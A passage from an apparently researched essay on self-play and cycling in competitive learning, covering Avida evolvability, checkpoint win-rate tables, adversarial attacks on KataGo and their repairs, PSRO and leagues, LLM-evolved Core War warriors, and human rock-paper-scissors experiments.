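A higher mutation rate and a better supply of useful mutants helped with different problems. When Kumawat and colleagues moved the programs to an environment with 127 new tasks, those from the fixed-rate runs did about equally well, whatever their history. Among programs whose mutation rates had evolved, those from the alternating environment acquired a median of about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original program and 18 for programs from an environment that switched every three generations. The same differences appeared when the researchers gave the evolved mutation rates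 to programs from the fixed-rate runs.

In Avida, the same populations evolved both a high mutation rate and easy access to the opposite type. The bacteria evolved similar solutions, but in separate metapopulations. The slipping gene in B made one particular change easier, while the broken repair genes in A and C increased mutations of every kind.

This suggests that ordinary competition can favour evolvability if the environment switches often enough for lineages to meet several reversals while still competing. But the result depends on the switching schedule. In an article on the 2025 study *The variability of evolvability*, SciTechDaily quotes its lead author, Csenge Petak, as saying that "the choice of variable environment can strongly influence the outcome." Avida's programs also couldn't sense their surroundings, so they couldn't respond by learning within a lifetime, and the penalties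 kept generalists from succeeding.

Unlike the bacteria, the programs did not cause the reversals, which followed a preset schedule. If they had, better switching could have made the reversals come faster, perhaps too fast for switching to remain useful. A population might also settle at a steady mixture, as in the hawk-dove game, with no further reversals to favour evolvability.

### Neural networks that recover in advance

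A neural network can also behave the same way at two points in training while its weights differ, so earlier cycles may affect how it learns in the next one. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found an effect of this kind in language models. They trained the models on one news article at a time, going through the same set in the same order five times. After training on each article, they measured how well the model predicted every article in the set.

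Networks usually forget old material as they learn new material. Yang and colleagues repeatedly trained a model with a billion weights on 100 articles in the same order. Its predictions of the first article got worse as training moved on, but on the second pass they began to improve after about the 60th article. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had lost. When the researchers shuffled the other articles on each pass, the model's predictions of the first article kept getting worse until that article returned.

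The model never saw two articles together, so it couldn't have learned their order by reading one after the other. The effect was stronger in larger models. It also appeared, more weakly, in models that started with random weights, so it didn't require earlier training.

Yang and colleagues built a simple model that reproduces the effect. Part of the network learns slowly and gives each article a position in an internal space. Another part learns quickly and moves to the position of the current article. When training turns to the next article, the fast part is still at the previous one, and the slow part shifts the new article towards it:

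new position = old position + k × (position of the previous article − old position)

Here k is a small fraction. After several passes through the articles in the same order, their positions form a circle, with the last article next to the first. As the fast part moves around this circle, it approaches the first article's position, and predictions of that article improve before training returns to it.

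But training the network on an article helped with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after. This suggests that the network had learned which articles were neighbours, but not necessarily which came next.

The advantage of a fixed order was largest just before the model trained on an article again. At that point, Yang and colleagues found that the billion-weight model's average prediction error on the article was 1.03 with a fixed order and 1.51 with a shuffled one. A learner that keeps meeting the same opponents in the same order might likewise relearn its responses faster each time, but the experiment didn't include opponents or penalties, and the researchers chose the order.

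Over several passes, the model's weights followed a helix, circling once per pass while gradually approaching values that worked well for every article. This is possible because the model can predict all the articles well at once. But in rock-paper-scissors, the best reply changes over the cycle, so a learner can always play it only if it can tell which stage of the cycle it is in.

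## What does plain self-play leave in a neural network?

In plain self-play, a network always plays against the newest copy of itself. What the network learns depends on the game. In games like rock-paper-scissors, it mostly learns to beat the latest copy, while in Go it develops very strong general skill with some large gaps.

Programs that play Go and chess this way usually combine a network with a search. The network looks at a position, gives a probability for each possible move and estimates who will win. The search uses these outputs to look ahead and pick a move. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the training loop:

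1. The program plays a game against itself, searching before each move.
2. It stores every position with the move it chose, and adds the result when the game ends.
3. After a batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities and estimates come closer to the stored moves and results.
4. The updated network plays both sides in the next batch.

Plain self-play does not compare the network with its older versions. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest version will also beat all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, training could turn a rock-player into a paper-player, then a scissors-player, then a rock-player again. Each version beats the one before, but the final rock-player loses to the paper-player from two updates earlier.

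Plain self-play also doesn't train the network to retain what it has learned. Once its opponents stop playing paper, a weakness against paper no longer lowers its reward, and later training can overwrite whatever it had learned about countering paper. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training methods, still lists this kind of forgetting as a limitation of self-play.

Once an agent trained against one fixed opponent wins nearly every game, small changes in its play barely affect the results, so it has little left to learn from. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves at the same rate as the agent.

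### Playing every checkpoint against every other

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. To look for cycles, researchers play each checkpoint against all the others and put the win rates in a table. Here is an invented example with four checkpoints, numbered in the order they were saved. Each row gives the win rate of the checkpoint on the left:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average |
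|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 50% | 30% | 26% | 22% | 32% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 70% | 50% | 26% | 62% | 52% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 74% | 74% | 50% | 26% | 56% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 78% | 38% | 74% | 50% | 60% |

Checkpoint 4 loses to checkpoint 2, which loses to checkpoint 3, which loses to checkpoint 4. A developer who tested each checkpoint only against the one before would miss this cycle and see steady progress, with win rates of 70%, 74% and 74%. The average doesn't show the cycle either, since it rises every time.

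The averages also depend on which checkpoints the developer saved. If the table included a second copy of checkpoint 2, checkpoint 3 would average 59.6% and checkpoint 4 would average 55.6%, so checkpoint 3 would rank first even though neither had changed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the same problem in Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers, so it can't represent a cycle.

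Tables like this are still in use. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, used 200 rallies for each win rate, giving a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but not always. New checkpoints may also stop improving for reasons other than a cycle. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that self-play can stall even in games without cycles, because training gets stuck or the network is too limited.

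A table of results between saved checkpoints shows a weakness only if one of those checkpoints exploits it. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win against a frozen agent. Checkpoint 2 wins 62% of games against checkpoint 4, so checkpoint 4's exploitability is at least 12 percentage points above an even score, but another opponent might win far more.

Nobody can calculate the best response in a game as large as Go, so researchers freeze the agent and train a new opponent only to beat it. The opponent's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack therefore proves that the agent has a weakness, but the agent may still have one if the attack fails.

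### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every agent has a rating, and the result between two agents is the difference between their ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the pool of agents. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies this split to language models, uses an agent's average result against the pool as its rating.

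In the example, subtracting 50 from the averages gives ratings of −18, 2, 6 and 10. Checkpoint 4's rating is 8 points higher than checkpoint 2's, so based on the transitive part alone, it would win 58% of their games. It wins only 38%, so the cyclic part is −20 points. Against checkpoint 3, checkpoint 4 scores 24 points above even, and the transitive part accounts for only 4 of them. The other 20 come from countering checkpoint 3 in particular. Plain self-play rewards both kinds of gain equally.

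A cyclic part doesn't always mean that there is a cycle. Suppose A wins 55% of its games against both B and C, while B wins 95% against C. A beats both opponents, but B has the higher average because it beats C so heavily. The ratings predict that A will win only 40% of its games against B, and the split assigns the 15-point difference to the cyclic part. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can rank players wrongly in such games. Researchers therefore still have to check the table for actual loops.

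Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a purely cyclic game, the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc. An agent beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise, so self-play keeps pushing it clockwise. It beats all its versions from the last half-lap and loses to those from the half-lap before. An agent at the centre would tie with everybody, and agents are more exploitable the farther they are from it, but self-play circles the centre without approaching it, as in rock-paper-scissors.

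### Five ways of choosing opponents

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues looked for such cycles in neural networks in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020). Each game was ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The network could see the last three rounds, and the player with more points at the end won. They trained networks with different rules for choosing opponents, saved 100 checkpoints from each training run and estimated each win rate from 30 games.

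| Opponents during training | Pattern among the checkpoints |
|---|---|
| The newest copy only | Each beat the version just before it, but switched between winning and losing against the others |
| All past versions, strongly favouring recent ones | Similar cycles |
| Past versions from the later half of training so far | Each tended to beat the versions in that half and lose to those just before it |
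| All past versions, equally often | Each beat most earlier versions |
| An equilibrium mixture of past versions | Those after the 37th lost to the 20th to 26th |

With 30 games, a win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a single surprising one means little. Bands of wins and losses are harder to explain by chance. Each pattern in the table comes from one training run, though Hernandez and colleagues describe these runs as representative. The game is also unusually cyclic, so the results may not carry over to games that depend more on skill.

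Playing at random is an equilibrium strategy here too, and Hernandez and colleagues argue that an untrained network probably plays roughly at random. If so, plain self-play made a hard-to-exploit network easier to exploit, even though each version beat the one before.

Yet when Hernandez and colleagues compared whole sets of checkpoints, with each side using its best mixture, the set from plain self-play did surprisingly well, matching or beating the others. They suggest that plain self-play quickly passed through rock, paper and scissors, and that a mixture of those three can imitate almost any strategy in this game.

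Balduzzi and colleagues found something similar in Colonel Blotto, where two players each divide 10 coins among three areas and win the areas where they placed more. The final agent from self-play did worse than the sets of agents from three other methods, but the set of all agents self-play had produced slightly outperformed two of those three sets. Self-play had found useful strategies in both games, but the last network didn't retain them all.

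### Are cycles widest at middling skill?

Self-play has nevertheless produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation in which a game's strategies form a spinning top, with height representing skill and width the amount of cycling at that level. There are few ways to lose to everybody, many styles of middling play that beat one another in cycles, and few ways to play extremely well. A program that starts fairly high up, for example because it uses search, would then meet few cycles as it improves.

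Czarnecki and colleagues proved that very long cycles exist in Go. In their construction, each player first identifies its strategy by the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board. Both players then consult the same list, which gives the winner for every pair of strategies, and the loser resigns. Half a board can encode about 1,000 bits, and the list can contain any pattern of wins, so it can include a cycle of 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play like this, and the proof doesn't show how much cycling there is among good players.

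To gather evidence on the shape, the researchers created about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead. Some players tried to lose. To sort each pool into layers, the researchers found its equilibrium mixture, put every player in that mixture into the top layer, removed those players and repeated this with the rest. In the four-checkpoint example, the equilibrium uses checkpoints 2, 3 and 4 in shares of 40%, 20% and 40%, so these form the top layer and checkpoint 1 is alone in the second.

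In the games that people play for fun, the layers were largest at middling skill and smaller at low and high skill. Colonel Blotto and a simplified form of poker didn't fit this pattern. In Blotto, the layers kept growing as skill increased.

The Go boards in this test had only 3×3 or 4×4 points, compared with 19×19 on a full board. For the video game StarCraft II, the researchers used 900 agents from a single training project, AlphaStar. They warn that the shape partly reflects how that project worked. Its earliest agents looked as if they were trying to lose, because later agents had trained to beat them.

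Human games give some support. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than a billion records of online chess games and found that cycling peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. Most players' ratings are also in that range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the cycles make it hard to improve. But online sites typically give all newcomers the same starting rating, which could also keep many players near the middle. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Bertrand and colleagues found that results among strong chess players fitted a transitive ordering well, and StarCraft II results less well.

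Nearly all of these players were trying to play well against opponents in general, so the data provide little evidence about an opponent trained to beat one particular player.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents of that kind against a frozen copy of KataGo. KataGo had learned by self-play and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

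The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. When the researchers added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. With 4,096 visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97% of games against it. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games.

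This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor player. It loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. He then won over 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server without any help from a computer.

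KataGo seems to have had the ring weakness for most of its training, so the weakness doesn't look like forgetting. The adversary trained against the final network also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, though not against a much earlier one. In the terms of the freezing test, the weakness is a lasting disposition to overrate the safety of ring-shaped groups, whoever the opponent is. This is closest to the "biased valuation" in the first section's table.

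But there is no sign that a reversing reward produced this bias. More likely, the reward failed to correct it. Both sides in self-play used the same faulty estimates, so neither had much reason to attack a ring. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to fix the weaknesses that are easy to discover, which leaves the ones that its own style of play rarely exposes.

They also see the attack as evidence against the spinning top, because it creates a cycle that includes a superhuman player. In a pool of only KataGo, the adversary and an amateur, Czarnecki and colleagues' method would put all three in the top layer. A defender could reply that KataGo is still far from perfect play and so belongs in the wide part of the spinning top. That may be right, but then we learn little about how close a program is to the tip by seeing it beat every human professional.

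### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning and lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. It won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

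In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on later versions and tried two others. Each time, they trained new adversaries against the repaired program.

| Repair | How often new adversaries won |
|---|---|
| Starting some self-play games from ring positions | 91% at 512 visits (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 version) |
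| Nine rounds of training KataGo and an adversary against each other | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 visits, for a different adversary |
| Replacing the type of network | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All these search levels are well above the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues take as the threshold for superhuman play by KataGo. The replacement network was weaker and reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other adversaries in the table all captured rings.

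The repairs made attacks harder. Defending against an adversary that no longer changed took little compute, and the adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But KataGo's defence against one kind of ring often failed against another, though human players would find the various kinds about equally easy to deal with. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings without learning the general idea.

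The nine rounds also show why a checkpoint table isn't enough. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo typically beat all the earlier adversaries, and each new adversary could beat the earlier versions of KataGo. The table showed progress on both sides and no sign of a cycle. Yet an adversary trained with less than 5% of the final version's compute beat that version in 81% of games at 512 visits.

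The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer had the same weakness, and lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

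Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may discourage exploration. But the transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a Go program of similar strength trained without self-play.

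## What lasts when agents train against past or varied opponents?

Plain self-play trains a network only to beat its newest copy. Developers change this mainly by giving the network other opponents, such as its older versions, or by penalising it for straying too far from a reference policy. Some of these methods produce a single network, while others produce an average of many versions or a collection of agents that is strong only as a group.

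### Averaging over the past

In each round of fictitious play, a learner finds the best reply to the average of its opponent's past play. In the version described in *DiffFP*, the learner then adds this reply to its own average with a weight of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of strategies already in the average.

Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against the average of its own past moves, starting with rock. When two moves are equally good, it picks the one it didn't just play.

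| Rounds completed | Newest reply | Rock, paper and scissors played so far | Most an opponent can win per game against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 0.11 |
| 99 | Rock | 34, 32, 33 | 0.01 |

The useful product of fictitious play is the average of the replies, which becomes very hard to exploit. The newest reply is always a single move that an opponent can beat every time.

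With neural networks, the method is usually called fictitious self-play. Developers can preserve the average strategy by keeping every old version and picking one at random before each game, or by training a second network to imitate the old versions' combined play. The newest network alone is only a reply to that average.

In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) trained each network against an average of past versions of itself, then froze it and trained a fresh opponent to beat it. The fresh opponents won 86% of games in both Connect Four and Othello. Those trained to beat networks from plain self-play won 79% in Connect Four and 94% in Othello. Training against the past therefore made the final network slightly more exploitable in Connect Four and slightly less exploitable in Othello.

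### Past opponents and present ones

The disc game from the previous section helps explain this. Each agent is a point in a disc, and agents farther from the centre are more exploitable. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) calculated how an agent moves when it trains against different opponents.

The best direction for an agent to move depends only on its opponent's position. It is a quarter turn clockwise from the opponent's direction, as seen from the centre. A group of opponents gives the agent the same push as a single opponent at the group's average position.

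An agent that trains against its newest copy therefore moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre, so it travels in a circle.

When the agent trains against the average of all its past selves, that average trails behind it. If the average is 30 degrees behind, the push points 60 degrees from straight outward, so part of it carries the agent away from the centre. The agent spirals outward and becomes more exploitable. If the disc were large enough, the agent would be more than fifty times as far from the centre after one lap as when it started.

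Training against many varied opponents doesn't stop the cycling if they are all adapting at the same time. When many agents learn at once, each from the average of the others, their average position circles the centre just as a single agent does in self-play, and each agent keeps roughly the same position relative to the group. (In a small group, the members also rotate slowly around the group's own centre, in the opposite direction.) The differences between the agents last, but they come from where the agents started.

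These solutions hold only until an agent reaches the edge of the disc, where fictitious play can succeed. In the rock-paper-scissors example, every new reply is at an extreme, and the extremes average out to the equal mixture. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues also assume that training changes an agent's position in the disc directly. Training a real network changes its weights, which can move it along a different path.

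### Choosing which old opponents to play

Many projects keep a pool of frozen checkpoints and train one network against them. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) picks one checkpoint at the start of each episode, so the opponent stays the same throughout. The designers can favour recent checkpoints, which are usually stronger, or choose more evenly for variety.

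Choosing old opponents with equal probability wastes many games. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the network learns little from opponents that are much too weak or much too strong. Prioritized sampling uses the network's current win rate against each old opponent, w, to decide how often to play it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes two versions. One favours hard opponents, with weights proportional to (1 − w) raised to some power, and the other favours opponents of similar strength, with weights proportional to w(1 − w).

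Here is how a network would divide its games among three old opponents, using a power of 2 for the first version:

| Network's win rate against the opponent | Equal sampling | Favouring hard opponents | Favouring similar opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

This rewards the network for retaining old skills. If it loses the ability to beat the first opponent, its win rate falls and it plays that opponent more often. A single network remains at the end, since the pool of opponents is needed only during training.

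In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) tried the version that favours hard opponents on a simple fighting game whose attacks and defences counter one another in cycles. They compared it with two versions of PPO (a standard training algorithm) and a method that pulls a network towards a running average of its own weights. They trained five networks with each method.

Networks trained with prioritized sampling beat those from every other method over 2,400 games per pairing of methods. McDonald and colleagues then trained three new opponents to beat each frozen network. The networks from prioritized sampling were not significantly less exploitable than those from either version of PPO. With only five networks per method and little tuning, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it does show that beating the other networks did not guarantee being harder to exploit.

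As the networks from all the methods improved, they also became more likely to wait for the opponent to act. Waiting may be sensible against skilled opponents that punish mistakes, but the networks increasingly failed to attack even an opponent that stood still.

### Keeping a collection

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, build a growing collection of agents:

1. Play all the agents in the collection against one another and put the average results in a table.
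2. Use the table to find an equilibrium mixture, meaning shares of the agents that no agent in the collection can beat on average.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add it to the collection and repeat.

If the first agent plays rock, the mixture is all rock, so the second agent learns paper. Paper beats rock, so the mixture becomes all paper, and the third agent learns scissors. The mixture is then one third each of rock, paper and scissors, and a fourth agent can at best break even against it.

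The collection of three agents lasts, along with each agent's share of it. None of the agents has learned to mix its moves, so the collection is a polymorphism, like a hawk-dove population of lifelong hawks and lifelong doves. An opponent that plays one game against a randomly chosen agent gains nothing from knowing how the collection works, but an opponent that plays the same agent repeatedly can work out which move is coming and win every time.

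PSRO requires much more testing as the collection of agents grows. Ten agents have 45 pairings to test, and a hundred have 4,950. DiffFP adds that developers with a limited budget have to cut each agent's training short, which fills the collection with poorly trained agents.

An average can be even slower to build in a large game. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) compared several methods with a fixed number of evaluations per game. Fictitious play finished closer to the equilibrium than PSRO in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but much farther away in versions with 100 and 1,000 moves.

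A league also keeps a collection of agents, but gives them different roles. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaStar project, whose StarCraft II agents reached the game's top rank in 2019. The league's main agents trained against one another and against frozen past members, with prioritized sampling. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter could succeed with a trick that would fail against most other players. Frozen copies of the exploiters were added to the collection, so the main agents had to learn to counter their tricks.

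This training produced hundreds of agents, but its goal was a strong main agent for each of StarCraft's three playable races. The main agents can only learn from the weaknesses that exploiters find. KataGo's nine rounds of training against adversaries were similar but on a smaller scale, and a new adversary could still beat the final network.

### Programs that fight their predecessors

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the number of past opponents matters using Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. Some warriors copy themselves, some scatter instructions that crash any program that runs them, and some search the memory for opponents before attacking.

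Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against fixed targets. For each of 294 human-written warriors, a language model proposed and edited programs over 1,000 steps, while a search procedure kept the most successful ones. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one evolved program could win or draw. A single evolved program typically did so against only 27.9% of them, so the collection was strong because it contained a specialist for almost every opponent.

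They then ran the full procedure 96 times, starting each run from a different human-written warrior. In every round, the language model evolved a new warrior to fight earlier champions, all in the same memory. A warrior scored more the longer it survived and the fewer rivals survived alongside it. The round's winner became a champion and stayed unchanged in later rounds.

The history length, K, set how many recent champions a new warrior had to fight. It fought only the latest one when K = 1 and up to ten when K = 10.

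To measure general strength, Kumar and colleagues tested the champions in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or drew with a larger share of these warriors, at every history length. One of the warriors they present beat 80% of the human programs and drew with another 4%. The champions are fixed programs that learn nothing during a battle, so they had acquired some general skill before the battles.

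Kumar and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among sets of three champions and found 77% fewer with a longer history (K = 10) than with a shorter one (K = 1).

But champions also became more general with K = 1, when they fought only the latest champion. So a long history isn't necessary for general skill to develop, though it does reduce cycles. Plain self-play might not have produced the same result, because it doesn't keep earlier champions to build on. In these runs, each round's search began with all the earlier champions, whatever the value of K, so a warrior could inherit code from old champions it didn't have to beat. Later warriors also came after more rounds of editing, so some of their improvement may be due to the longer search.

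### The same behaviour from different code

Kumar and colleagues also asked whether separate runs were arriving at the same kind of warrior. They described a warrior's behaviour by its scores against each human program. To compare the warriors' code, they used a text embedding, which gives similar texts similar lists of numbers.

Over the rounds, the warriors from different runs became more alike in behaviour but, judging by its embeddings, not in code. A simple model could use these embeddings to explain about 46% of the variation in general strength, so they contained some information about what the code could do. Uninformative embeddings are therefore unlikely to be the reason the code didn't appear to converge.

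The runs may converge on similar behaviour because some traits help against almost any opponent. For example, warriors that started many processes tended to do best, since an opponent has to stop every process to win. A language model can write such a warrior in many ways, and the battles reward only what the program does.

The convergence was weak. It didn't appear in every run, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. If the trend followed their fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly over time within a single run, but this is partly a result of the design, because each warrior has to fight all its predecessors and one new champion makes little difference to a long list of opponents.

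Variety during the search also mattered. The search normally kept the best warrior for each combination of two traits, the number of processes it started and the amount of memory it used. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the single best one, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. *DEI*, a follow-up project, added another kind of variety by having several different language models evolve warriors and share their champions after each round. This produced more robust warriors than one model did alone.

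### Pulling a network towards a reference

Developers who want a single network can also change its training directly. They add a penalty that grows as the network's move probabilities get farther from those of a reference policy. Savcı compared three kinds of reference:

- a fixed policy, such as playing every move equally often
- a snapshot of the network, which stays frozen for a set number of updates until a newer copy replaces it
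- a running average of the network's past versions, which is the method Savcı calls GARIP

Suppose a learner is circling the equilibrium at a constant distance, and its past versions average out to the equilibrium. If training uses that average as a reference, so that every step also moves the learner 2% of the way towards it, the learner's distance from the equilibrium halves about every 34 steps. Using the same average as an opponent in the disc game pushes the learner outward instead.

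A fixed reference also stops the circling, but it keeps pulling the learner toward itself after the learner reaches the equilibrium. This does no harm in rock-paper-scissors if the reference plays each move a third of the time, since that is the equilibrium. But in random games with ten moves per player, Savcı found that learners with a fixed reference were still exploitable after 5,000 steps. The combined amount that best-responding opponents could win from the two players was 0.12 with the fixed reference, 0.09 with snapshots, 0.003 with a running average and 2.5 with plain self-play.

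The running average isn't guaranteed to work. Savcı proved that the learner converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium that uses every move, but not that it converges from every starting point. In larger games, a strong pull toward the average sometimes made the learner and its average settle together on a mixture that opponents could still exploit. Such a learner would look stable only because it was being pulled toward its own past play.

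Shi and colleagues developed a related method for evolving populations. They score each candidate partly against current opponents and partly against a "marker", a long-lasting individual that changes only when a candidate meets certain conditions. In rock-paper-scissors, strategies came close to the equilibrium with a marker but drifted away from it without one.

### When a reference helps and when it hurts

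Savcı then trained neural networks on four board games, with eight runs of each method. The table shows how often a freshly trained opponent beat the frozen network, so lower numbers are better:

| Game | Plain self-play | Fixed reference | Snapshot | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
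| Hex | 93% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Both moving references helped a lot in Connect Four and Othello. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play produced the least exploitable network, which also won 59% of its games against the network with the running average and lost 40%. In Hex, none of the methods produced a robust player.

Savcı argues that a moving reference helps only where plain self-play cycles. In Animal Shogi, plain self-play became steadily less exploitable during training, so there was no cycling to stop, and pulling the network toward the reference only held it back. In Connect Four and Othello, plain self-play remained highly exploitable throughout training.

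This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for cycles in the board games is indirect. A network can remain exploitable because it keeps replacing one strategy with another, or because, like KataGo, it has a weakness that training never corrects. To tell these causes apart, Savcı would have to play the checkpoints against one another and look for cycles. The pattern also depends heavily on Animal Shogi, the only one of the four board games in which plain self-play improved steadily.

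A moving reference can also do harm if it is too far out of date, because it pulls the network back towards a policy that training has already left behind. Savcı measured this in the Coin Game, in which two players compete to collect coins. When the reference was a snapshot replaced every 200 updates, 10 of 40 networks collapsed into easily exploitable play. The snapshot was 100 updates old on average, but almost 200 just before each replacement. None of the 40 networks collapsed when the reference was a running average that was always about 100 updates behind, but up to 75% did with much slower averaging.

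The fighting game gives some evidence against moving references. Its strategies counter one another in cycles, so a running average should help if Savcı's explanation is right. In McDonald and colleagues' tests, networks trained with a running average beat those from both versions of PPO. But new opponents exploited them more than they exploited networks from any other method, although the difference was statistically significant only in the comparison with prioritized sampling. The average may have lagged too far behind, since McDonald and colleagues did little tuning. Finding out would require repeating the test with faster and slower averages.

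## Do people and trained agents learn to read their opponents?

A player can follow the same rule throughout and still behave differently against different opponents. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who follows the rule "play the move that beats your opponent's last move" plays paper among rock-players and rock among scissors-players. In the freezing test, this counts as a response to opponents.

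Behaviour can also keep changing when both players have fixed rules. Suppose two players follow this rule against each other, starting with rock against paper:

| Round | First player | Second player | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Second |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | First |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Second |
| 4 | Paper | Rock | First |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | Second |
| 6 | Rock | Scissors | First |

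Round 7 is the same as round 1, and the moves follow the six-step cycle from Shapley's game. Unlike the players in that game, neither player here learns anything, but a researcher who recorded only the moves couldn't tell the two cases apart.

An opponent who knows the rule can beat it every time. After playing rock, the opponent knows that paper is coming and plays scissors. The rule then produces rock, so the opponent plays paper, and so on. The loser still plays each move a third of the time, as in the equilibrium mixture. We therefore can't tell whether a player is exploitable from how often they play each move, because the weakness is in the order of the moves.

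But against somebody who always plays rock, the rule wins every round after the first, while the equilibrium mixture only breaks even. So a conditional rule is worth using if the opponent is easier to predict than the player who uses it.

### What people do after a win or a loss

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, recruited 360 students at Zhejiang University and divided them into 60 groups of six, each of which played 300 rounds. A computer paired the players in each group at random every round, then showed them both moves and their own payoff. A loss earned nothing, a tie earned 1 point, and a win earned 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 points, depending on the group. The standard game has a win worth 2 points. In theory, groups should spiral in to the equal mixture of the three moves when a win is worth more than that, and spiral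 out when it is worth less.

On average, the students played 36% rock, 33% paper and 32% scissors, which is close to the equal mixture. But 48 of the 59 groups analysed cycled overall from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. The average speed was one cycle every 32 to 56 rounds, depending on the value of a win, though the differences were not statistically significant. The cycling was slightly faster in the second half of the session, so it didn't fade with practice.

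(In the 60th group, where a win earned only 1.1, all six players settled on rock after 72 rounds and never left it. They each got 1 point per round, compared with 0.7 under the equal mixture. Any of them could have earned 1.1 by switching to paper.)

The cycles seem to come from how students reacted to their last result. After a win, they most often repeated the move. After a loss, if a win was worth at least 2 points, they most often switched to the move that beats what the opponent had just played. Both reactions fit the rule at the start of this section, since someone who has just beaten rock with paper follows it by repeating paper. The students followed the rule only loosely, which made them harder to exploit than the imaginary players in the table.

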